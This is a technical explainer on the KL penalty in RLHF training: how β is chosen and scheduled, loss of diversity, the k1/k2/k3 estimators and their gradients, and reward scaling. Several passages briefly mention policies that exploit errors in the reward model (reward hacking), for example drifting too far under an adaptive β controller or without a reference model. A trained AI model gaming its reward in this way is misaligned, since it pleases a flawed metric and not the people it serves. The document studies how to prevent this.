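The first row is easy to interpret using the Bradley–Terry model, under which a gap of 1 point means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time, or 2.7 to 1. With β at 1 and the scores unchanged, the optimal policy would choose between the two responses in the same proportion as people do. Any smaller β exaggerates their preference.

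When the reference probabilities differ, one point of score offsets 1/β nats of reference log-probability. At β = 0.05, a response that scores 1 point higher than another ends up more likely unless the reference model makes it less likely by more than 20 nats, a factor of about 500 million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula in a small simulation with two good responses. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy's preference switched from the first to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

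### Why training length matters as much as β

Real runs with β at 0.05 end far short of these optima. As a rough approximation, suppose that the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Reweighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ moves the distribution up by 1/β points, and the KL divergence of the optimal policy is $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats. At β = 0.05, the shift is 20 standard deviations and the divergence is 200 nats. In a 53-token summary, the policy would typically have to give each token about 40 times the reference model's probability. Actual scores stop far short of 20 standard deviations above the mean, so the true optimum is less extreme, but it still consists almost entirely of the best responses the reference model could produce.

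In its 2019 story experiments, OpenAI aimed for a divergence of only 6 to 10 nats. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a policy trained to its optimum would reach that divergence with β between about 0.2 and 0.3. At a β of 0.05 or 0.02, the penalty slows the drift, but the run ends before the penalty and the score balance, so the learning rate and the number of updates also help keep the divergence low.

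*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compares trained policies directly with the optimal policy. The researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward, so they knew every continuation's exact reward. They estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula above. After training on 2 million continuations, as in the main experiments, the PPO policies earned significantly less reward than the best possible policy with the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap. The researchers could check this only at small divergences, because the estimate requires roughly exponentially more samples as the divergence grows.

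Longer training can also worsen benchmark results, even with a fixed β. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled their runs from 256,000 to 512,000 responses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's results on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate and the length of the run.

### Published values and the evidence for them

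Developers sometimes choose β informally. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarizing whole novels, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write that they picked it "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable. The table lists their value alongside others.

| Project | Task | β | How the researchers chose or tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
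| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | News summaries | 0.1 | Fixed value |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Fixed value |
| Huang and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 0.05 | Copied from OpenAI's 2020 project |
| Wu and colleagues | Summaries of novels | 0.02, after trying 0.01 and 0.03 | Aimed at a KL range |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General instructions | 0.02 | Compared values using human ratings |
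| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | Helpful and harmless dialogue | 0.05 | Compared training curves |
| Anthropic, as reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | Assistant dialogue | 0.001 | Saw no significant effect |

The strongest evidence is the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, because people judged the results. Labellers rated responses from models trained with different values of β on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best around 0.01 and 0.02. These runs included the pretraining bonus, so the poor ratings at 0 show that the bonus didn't make the penalty unnecessary. Ratings were poor at 2 because PPO can hardly change the model with a penalty that strong. Under the bell-curve assumption, the optimal policy at β = 2 is only about 0.1 nats from the reference model.

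*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports that the penalty was critical to stability when training a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on Chinese prompts. With plain PPO and no penalty, the reward score kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that scored well, and its responses became longer and more predictable. With β at 0.05, training stayed stable for much longer, and the responses improved considerably even though the KL divergence stayed near zero. Weaker penalties led to higher scores and more drift.

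The researchers also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which needs no reference model. The bonus could also stabilize training, but only with a precisely tuned clipping threshold, and changing that threshold by 10% made training fail. They recommend the KL penalty.

Anthropic's finding doesn't necessarily contradict this. At β = 0.001, even a response that has drifted by 100 nats loses only 0.1 points, so the penalty should have little effect. We can infer almost nothing from that about the effect of β = 0.05.

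Other differences between the projects probably contribute to the disagreement. The same β has a stronger effect when scores are less spread out, because the optimal policy depends on the ratio of score to β. The total penalty also tends to grow with response length, because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.05, a 24-token continuation loses 0.06 points and a 300-token answer loses 0.75.

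The advantage calculation may explain why a KL coefficient of 0.05 had such a strong effect in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. The researchers set λ to 0.9, so a token 50 places before the end gets only 0.5% of the score directly, and the penalty can dominate its update if the critic is poor. However, they recommended training the critic before PPO and found that this made training more stable.

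The projects also measured success differently. A penalty that keeps training stable for 10,000 steps, the length of the longest run in *Secrets of RLHF*, may be stronger than necessary for the 500 batches that Ouyang and colleagues used. Their range of 0.01 to 0.02 is a sensible place to start if the scores have a similar spread and the run is of similar length. Otherwise developers have to try several values, ideally spaced by factors of two or three, and have people compare the results.

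Many researchers take their settings from an open library. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, used the default PPO settings of Hugging Face's TRL library for experiments on Reddit summaries and dialogue. It then varied β for both PPO and its own algorithm and compared the rewards they reached at each KL divergence. This is fairer than comparing two algorithms at a single β, because one may earn a higher reward just by drifting further from the reference model.

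### Steering β towards a target

Developers can also choose the KL divergence they want and let the program adjust β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* introduced such a controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. At each step $t$, the program computes a relative error, limits it to ±0.2 and changes β in proportion:

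$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats and β is 0.05. If the measured divergence is 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%, to 0.0505. At 12 nats or more, the error stays at 0.2, so β never changes by more than 2% in one step. Doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

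This slowness matters at the start of training, when the divergence is zero and the controller lowers β by 2% at every step. If the policy takes 50 steps to get near the target, β will have fallen to about a third of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot before β recovers. The story experiments had plenty of time to correct this because they ran for almost 2,000 batches, but a short run needs a better starting value.

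A target is easier to set than a coefficient when the scale of the scores is unfamiliar or changes during the project, for instance when the developers retrain the reward model. If every score doubles, the controller gradually doubles β and the policy ends up at about the same divergence. A target also makes comparisons between reward models or amounts of data fairer, since all the policies have drifted equally far. Wu and colleagues did much the same by hand when they chose β to reach a certain range of divergence.

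The KL target has to suit the length of the responses. Ten nats is about 0.4 nats per token over 24 tokens, but only 0.03 over 300. More seriously, the controller pushes the policy to the target even if the extra drift doesn't improve the score. Under a fixed β, the optimal policy is at the point where one more nat of divergence would raise the score by β points. If the score levels off at 6 nats and the target is 10, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy drifts further for almost no gain. The policy may then start to exploit errors in the reward model, so a fixed β is safer in that case.

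Researchers still use the controller with PPO. *ClaHF* (2026) applies it to text classification, where the policy outputs a probability for each class instead of writing a response. Another option is to lower β on a fixed schedule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a schedule that divided β by 2 in the second stage of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. This did notably better than a constant β, but less well than periodically replacing the reference model.

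### Loss of diversity

Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give every prompt its single highest-scoring response. Korbak points out that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. He argues that a realistic spread of probability is useful even to someone who wants only the best translation or summary, because it shows how uncertain the policy is and because the single most probable output of a language model is often poor.

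The KL penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference model could write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is very weak, because even a probability of one in 500 million satisfies it. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of only 0.1 points makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable. They conclude that at low β the objective itself specifies a loss of diversity, so better optimization would reduce diversity further.

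This is a particular problem for learned scores, because small gaps mean little. A gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time, but at β = 0.02 the optimal policy would favour that response by 148 to 1.

Exact ties, which are common when a program checks answers, cause a different problem. If two responses have the same score, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as under the reference model. Changing β doesn't affect this ratio, so a response that was much rarer than an equally good one stays much rarer.

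GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on language models without using PPO. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model the same reward for writing "1" or "2" and tried several values of β. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which had been more likely at the start. Equal rewards would preserve the original odds at the optimum, so the training process seems to add to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also argues that weak regularization is an incomplete explanation, and attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward.

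Their experiment with a learned reward model gave less dramatic results. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on user prompts with RLOO, a critic-free method like GRPO, and the average score rose from 10.9 to 15.6. The change in diversity depended heavily on how they measured it. Diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192, while diversity of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.514. The average number of functionally distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.88, a change well within the margin of error.

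Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the policy's responses to become less diverse. RLHF uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes the policy for making any of them too unlikely. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the reverse KL drives the policy towards a single solution. In its experiments on problems with checkable answers, training with the reverse KL produced one style of solution, while training with the forward KL produced several.

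GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this reasoning applies to models too simple to match the optimal policy. A flexible enough model can match it in either case, so the model's diversity depends on whether the optimum is diverse. But real models may not be flexible enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model can't represent the optimum, a small β favours whichever reachable policy has the highest average reward, however much variety it has lost. Suppose a varied policy has an average reward of 1.0 and a divergence of 5 nats, while a narrow one has an average reward of 1.3 and a divergence of 15 nats. The objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence. At β = 0.05 the varied policy scores higher, with 0.75 against 0.55. At β = 0.02 the narrow one scores higher, with 1.0 against 0.9.

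A stronger penalty can preserve diversity, but how much it hurts performance varies greatly between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model, using checkable tasks and a variant of GRPO, and compared the results mainly with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.93, against 0.56 with replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. However, the model's diversity on this task was already 0.91 before training. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 21% of problems with the same β, compared with 82% with replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in planning tasks, and argues that the penalty helps when the starting model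 is already capable and hurts when it is weak.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method picks a threshold for a good response, and from the responses above it chooses the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$. Every response $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

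The extra term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so the optimal policy gives all the good responses the same probability. In the experiment on user prompts with the reverse KL, the average number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14 and the score was almost unchanged at 15.4, but diversity in meaning did not improve. The method treats all responses above the threshold as equally good, which is reasonable only if the reward model can't reliably rank them.

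The choice of reference model affects diversity in PPO as well. Wu and colleagues trained their summarization models in several rounds and considered using each round's PPO policy as both the starting point and the reference for the next. They found that reinforcement learning reduced variety in unhelpful ways. At one point the policy strongly favoured summaries that began with a character's name followed by "reflects". A penalty measured from that policy would have preserved the pattern, so in every round they used the latest supervised model as the starting point and the reference.

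## Estimating the KL term and placing it in the reward or the loss

The program can't compute the KL divergence exactly, so β multiplies an estimate. Developers choose how to calculate the estimate and whether to subtract it from the reward, as the 2019 PPO code does, or add it to the loss as a separate term. They have to make these choices together, because a formula that measures the divergence more precisely may still push the policy in the wrong direction.

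### Three estimators

Calculating the KL term exactly would mean adding up the log-ratios of all the responses the policy could write, each weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible sequences of 53 tokens, the length Huang and colleagues used for Reddit summaries. So the program averages the log-ratios over the responses in the batch instead.

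The three usual formulas come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls them k1, k2 and k3. If $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, then

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

k1 is the ordinary log-ratio. The table gives all three for a token that the policy favours and a token that it has nearly abandoned.

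| Estimator | Policy 0.5, reference 0.25 | Policy 0.01, reference 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −3.0 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 16.0 |

A KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for every token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does. Its average comes out right only after many positive and negative values have cancelled, which makes it noisy. k2 and k3 are never negative. k3 is k1 plus the term $u-1$, which averages zero over the policy's own tokens because

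$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)=1$$

Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Adding it does not change the estimate's average, and it tends to be high where k1 is low, so it cancels some of the noise.

A two-word vocabulary is small enough to check the estimators for bias by hand. If the policy gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the true divergence is 0.144 nats. k1 is 0.69 for the first word and −0.41 for the second, and k3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.144, so they are unbiased. k2 is biased because it averages 0.161, about 12% too high.

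Schulman measured the noise of the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, a single k1 sample had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value for k1, k2 and k3), but k2 was 25% too high on average. He concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2.

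*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes another way to reduce the noise, a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. At each position it averages the log-ratio over the whole vocabulary, so the only randomness left comes from the sampled text before that position. This requires both models' full distributions at every position, whereas k1 requires only each model's log-probability for the sampled token.

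### An unbiased estimate can give the wrong gradient

All of this concerns how well a formula measures the divergence. Training uses the gradient, which is a different matter. For any estimate $k(y)$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

The second term arises because a change in the parameters also changes which responses the policy writes. Software that differentiates a loss doesn't differentiate through the sampling step, so an estimate in the loss produces only the first term. PPO treats rewards as fixed numbers and uses them to weight the gradient of the log-probability, so an estimate in the reward produces only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025)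 work out the consequences for each formula.

For k1, the gradient of the estimate is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and its average vanishes:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

The second term is then the whole gradient, so k1 in the reward is correct. If k1 is in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so it does nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model at any β and only adds noise, which grows with β.

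For k3, the gradient of the estimate is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The 1 drops out for the same reason as before, leaving

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses. k3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the reference model, but it optimizes a different objective from the one developers wrote down. The gradients from k3 in the loss and k3 in the reward must add up to the correct gradient, so k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus that of the forward KL. Close to the reference model, these nearly cancel. In the two-word example, k3 in the reward gives only 9% of the correct gradient, and k3 in the loss gives 91%.

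k2 is the odd one out. As a measurement it is biased, but its gradient is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so k2 in the loss gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward.

Each option multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ for a sampled token by some number, so the options can be compared by that number. Kezhao Liu and colleagues (2025) also judge the options by their gradients in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. In the table, a positive number makes the token less likely and a negative number makes it more likely. For simplicity, each response is a single token.

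| Estimate and placement | Policy 0.5, reference 0.25 | Policy 0.01, reference 0.2 | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.69 | −3.0 | Correct |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | 0.69 | −3.0 | Correct |
| k3 in the loss | 0.5 | −19 | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | 0.19 | 16.0 | Correct minus forward KL |

The column for the nearly abandoned token shows the problem with putting k3 in the reward. The policy has made this token 20 times rarer than it was, and a penalty for drifting should make it more likely again. With β at 0.05, k1 adds 0.15 to the reward when the policy samples the token, but k3 subtracts 0.8, so PPO makes the token even rarer. Because the k3 term can only lower the reward, it can't encourage the policy to sample a token whose probability has fallen too far.

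k3 in the loss moves both tokens the right way, but it leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy under a forward KL penalty as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-r(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with scores 1 point apart, and set β to 0.05. The intended objective favours the better one by about 500 million to 1. Under the forward KL the odds are 40 to 1.

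Each token in a response affects the log-ratios of all the tokens after it, because it changes what the policy goes on to write. A loss computed token by token leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos show that it gives a partial gradient at best, even with k2, and that the k3 version doesn't match any divergence between whole responses. Putting the penalty in PPO's reward avoids the problem because, with γ at 1, the advantage of an early token includes the penalties on later tokens, either directly or through the critic's predictions.

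A simple fix is to put the same KL estimate in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both terms of the product rule, so any unbiased estimate gives the correct gradient, as long as the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses.

### Experiments on the four common combinations

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They used RLOO, which has no critic, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. A program checked the answers. They sampled five responses per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

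| Combination | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best final results |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β; otherwise much like having no penalty |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, but weaker than k1 in the reward |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was less stable than Qwen and became unstable at every β except 0.1. The paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about whether the Qwen run at β = 0.1 was stable. Shah and colleagues say the instability likely comes from the zero-mean noise that k1 adds to the gradient.

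They then compared the two stable combinations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, using three random seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). So only the Qwen results support the claim that a correct gradient helps *especially* on unfamiliar tasks. They also measured entropy and forward KL during training, and say that neither explains the difference.

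The repair also worked in a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss did best on the science questions, and using k1 in the reward did best on mathematics. Every combination with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone.

Tang and Munos found a smaller difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence, probably because the forward and reverse KL are almost equal when the policy stays close to the reference model. The difference became large when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, because the two models started far apart. A correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced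 it even faster.

The two results are compatible, but they show a weakness in the comparison by Shah and colleagues, which matched runs by β rather than by the divergence they reached. Lower values of β gave better results throughout, so if k3 in the loss restrains the policy more at the same β, some of its deficit comes from the strength of the penalty rather than its direction. The forward KL stayed lower in those runs, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

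One set of results seems to contradict the rest. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO, and every run with the penalty in the reward collapsed. This happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct, each with a score of 1, and their log-ratios are 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalties only reduce the rewards to between 0.998 and 0.992. After normalization, however, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as strong a signal as the difference between right and wrong answers usually gives. A β ten times smaller would produce the same advantages.

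Yao and colleagues therefore normalize only the scores and then subtract the penalty, which for each token is β times the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. With this method, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 64% of the AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 51% when the penalty was in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model did worse with this method, solving 41% compared with 47%. RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which is probably why k1 in the reward was stable for Shah and colleagues. PPO with a critic doesn't normalize by group either. Most PPO programs rescale advantages over a whole batch, which changes the score and the penalty by the same factor.

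### What carries over to preference training

None of these experiments used human preferences, so only the algebra is certain to apply to preference fine-tuning. The algebra does not depend on where the score comes from, so k1 in the loss is just as useless, and k3 in the reward just as harmful, with a learned reward model as with an answer checker.

The gains may well differ in size when the reward is a learned score. When a program checks the answers, the penalty mostly hurts performance. Lower β meant higher accuracy on MATH, and when Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. But with a learned score, keeping the policy close to the reference model can improve the result.

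That gives PPO users a further reason to avoid k3 in the loss. The factor that multiplies its gradient, $1-u$, never exceeds 1. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.0005, k1 in the reward weights the token by 6.9 and k3 in the loss by 0.999. If the policy gives a token only double the reference probability, the weights are 0.69 and 0.5. A token that the reference model would almost never write therefore gets about ten times the weight of a mildly preferred one under k1, but only about twice the weight under k3. A reward model is most likely to make errors on such unlikely text. This argument follows from the formulas, and neither Shah and colleagues nor Tang and Munos tested it with a learned reward.

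Preference training usually puts k1 in the reward, which is correct. OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects did this, as did Huang and colleagues. Tang and Munos list the 2019 code among the releases that differentiate the estimate as a loss, but this appears to be a mistake. Problems arise when developers copy k3 in the loss from GRPO, which made it popular, or switch the reward to k3 because it measures the divergence better. k3 is still a good choice for charting the divergence, because a chart doesn't use its gradient.

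Shah and colleagues list the settings that put a k1 penalty in the reward in three common libraries. Developers have to set the estimator to "k1" in SkyRL and OpenRLHF, and to "kl" in VeRL, which is VeRL's name for the same formula. VeRL and SkyRL also need an option that puts the penalty in the reward, while in OpenRLHF developers have to leave the KL loss off.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* offers evidence from preference training, though on a broader question. It calls PPO's treatment of the penalty ad hoc and derives an algorithm that builds the penalty into the values it learns. A language model judge preferred the new algorithm's responses more often than PPO's, but the two methods performed equally well on the standard objective.

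### The penalty and PPO's limit on each update

After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the current policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. PPO corrects for this when the penalty is in the reward, because the penalty is then part of the advantage, which PPO multiplies by the ratio of new to old probability. A separate term in the loss normally gets no such correction, as Yao and colleagues point out. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the weights that restore the exact gradient. For a single token, multiplying the estimate by the probability ratio is enough. Because the ratio depends on the parameters, differentiating the product gives both terms of the product rule, so even k1 works in the loss.

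When Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch, k1 in the reward stayed stable, but k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became more unstable. Short delays between generating responses and updating on them therefore seem harmless if the penalty is k1 in the reward. With much longer delays, where other machines kept generating responses with policies 5 to 20 updates old, training on an arithmetic game was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

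When the KL penalty is part of the advantage, clipping applies to the penalty and the score together. Once the score has raised a token's probability by 20%, the objective goes flat for both, and nothing pulls the probability back down until the next batch, when the program computes a new log-ratio and the penalty on that token is larger.

Clipping doesn't limit the total drift over many batches, and the reference penalty alone would allow a large jump within one batch if the gain in score were big enough. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* argues that the two come into conflict as training proceeds, because the policy has to stay near both the reference model and its own latest version, and good policies may lie outside the overlap. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a high enough score can outweigh the reference penalty.

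The proposed remedy replaces the single penalty with two:

$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big)$$

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, the sum equals a single penalty measured from a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\alpha}$. As the policy improves, the blend moves with it. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the judge:

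| Method | Mean reward | Wins against the starting model | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 81% | – |
| Two penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88% | 59% |
| Two penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90% | 60% |

Clipping still helped slightly, so the second penalty didn't make it redundant.

Part of the gain may come from a weaker hold on the reference model. If each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays fixed, the policy settles where

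$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha\beta}\Big)$$

This is the optimum of the ordinary objective with αβ in place of β. With β at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the long-run coefficient on the reference penalty is only 0.005. The second penalty slows the policy's progress without changing where it ends up. However, the reported trade-off between reward and divergence is better than PPO's, which a weaker penalty alone wouldn't explain.

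They also turned the two-penalty objective into DAR, a form of weighted supervised fine-tuning that needs no critic. Averaged over three preference tasks, DAR beat the starting model 92% of the time, compared with 79% for PPO and 85% for GRPO. Setting α to 0, which removes the reference model, led to needlessly long responses, 8% of which had no end token. A policy kept close only to its previous version can still drift, over many small updates, into exploiting the reward.

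### Faults that corrupt the log-ratio

Every version of the penalty relies on two probabilities per token, and an error in either one changes what the policy learns. Dropout is the best-known cause of such errors. Huang and colleagues add that it disturbs PPO's ratio of new to old probability, which should be exactly 1 on the first pass over a batch. Developers can test for these problems before the first update, when every log-ratio in the penalty should be zero and every PPO ratio should be 1, apart from rounding.

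Padding causes subtler errors. If the code doesn't mask the padded positions after the end token, it adds log-ratios for tokens that aren't part of the response. A 20-token summary in a 53-token slot has 33 such positions, which at 0.05 nats each would add 1.65 nats to its log-ratio. Short summaries would therefore be penalized more for padding than long ones. The models aren't trained on the padding token, so their probabilities for it can differ greatly. If the policy gives it a probability of one in a million and the reference model one in a thousand, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is 992. With β at 0.05, a single unmasked position would add 0.35 to the reward under k1 and subtract almost 50 under k3.

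Generation requires padding in front of the prompt, but this padding is less risky if the program makes the network ignore it. When Huang and colleagues compared left and right padding with their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score differed by only 0.0005.

The tokens also have to come from the distribution whose probabilities the program uses. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the result no longer estimates either KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. Developers break this condition if they sample only from the most probable tokens but compute the log-ratios from the full distribution. Generating the text with a separate, faster program can also break it, because small numerical differences change the probabilities.

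k1 is the better alarm here. Its average over a small batch can dip below zero by chance, but an average that stays clearly negative means that the tokens don't come from the policy as measured. k3 can't go negative, so a chart of k3 would look normal. At the other extreme, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* advises that a very large divergence during training usually points to a bug or a broken model. Developers who let a controller adjust β need to catch such errors early, because the controller responds to the faulty number by changing the penalty for every response.

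## Centring and scaling the score

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, but the models' scores on the validation comparisons differed. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores had a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model's had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Most PPO programs therefore shift the score, rescale it, or both, but they do so at different points in the calculation, which changes what β means.

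### What the comparisons determine

Comparisons leave each prompt's zero point free. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this freedom while they train the reward model. To the Bradley–Terry loss they add a small multiple of

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

This term depends only on the sum of the two scores, so it pulls their midpoint towards zero without affecting the gap between them. Eisenstein and colleagues needed it to combine several reward models, because taking the median or the lowest score makes no sense if each model has its own zero point.

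The scale can be chosen less freely, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts gaps between scores into probabilities. Suppose a reward model picks the preferred response in 70% of new pairs and always puts the same gap between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the gap is 0.85, because the formula then gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of being preferred. Doubling every score raises the loss to 0.68, close to the 0.69 for a model that scores all responses equally.

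The reward models that Huang and colleagues trained with four random seeds at each size are consistent with this. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.7 ± 0.1 | 63% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 67% |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 69% |

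The mean score varies much more from seed to seed than the spread does. The spread also differs between sizes, but these differences don't correspond to differences in accuracy.

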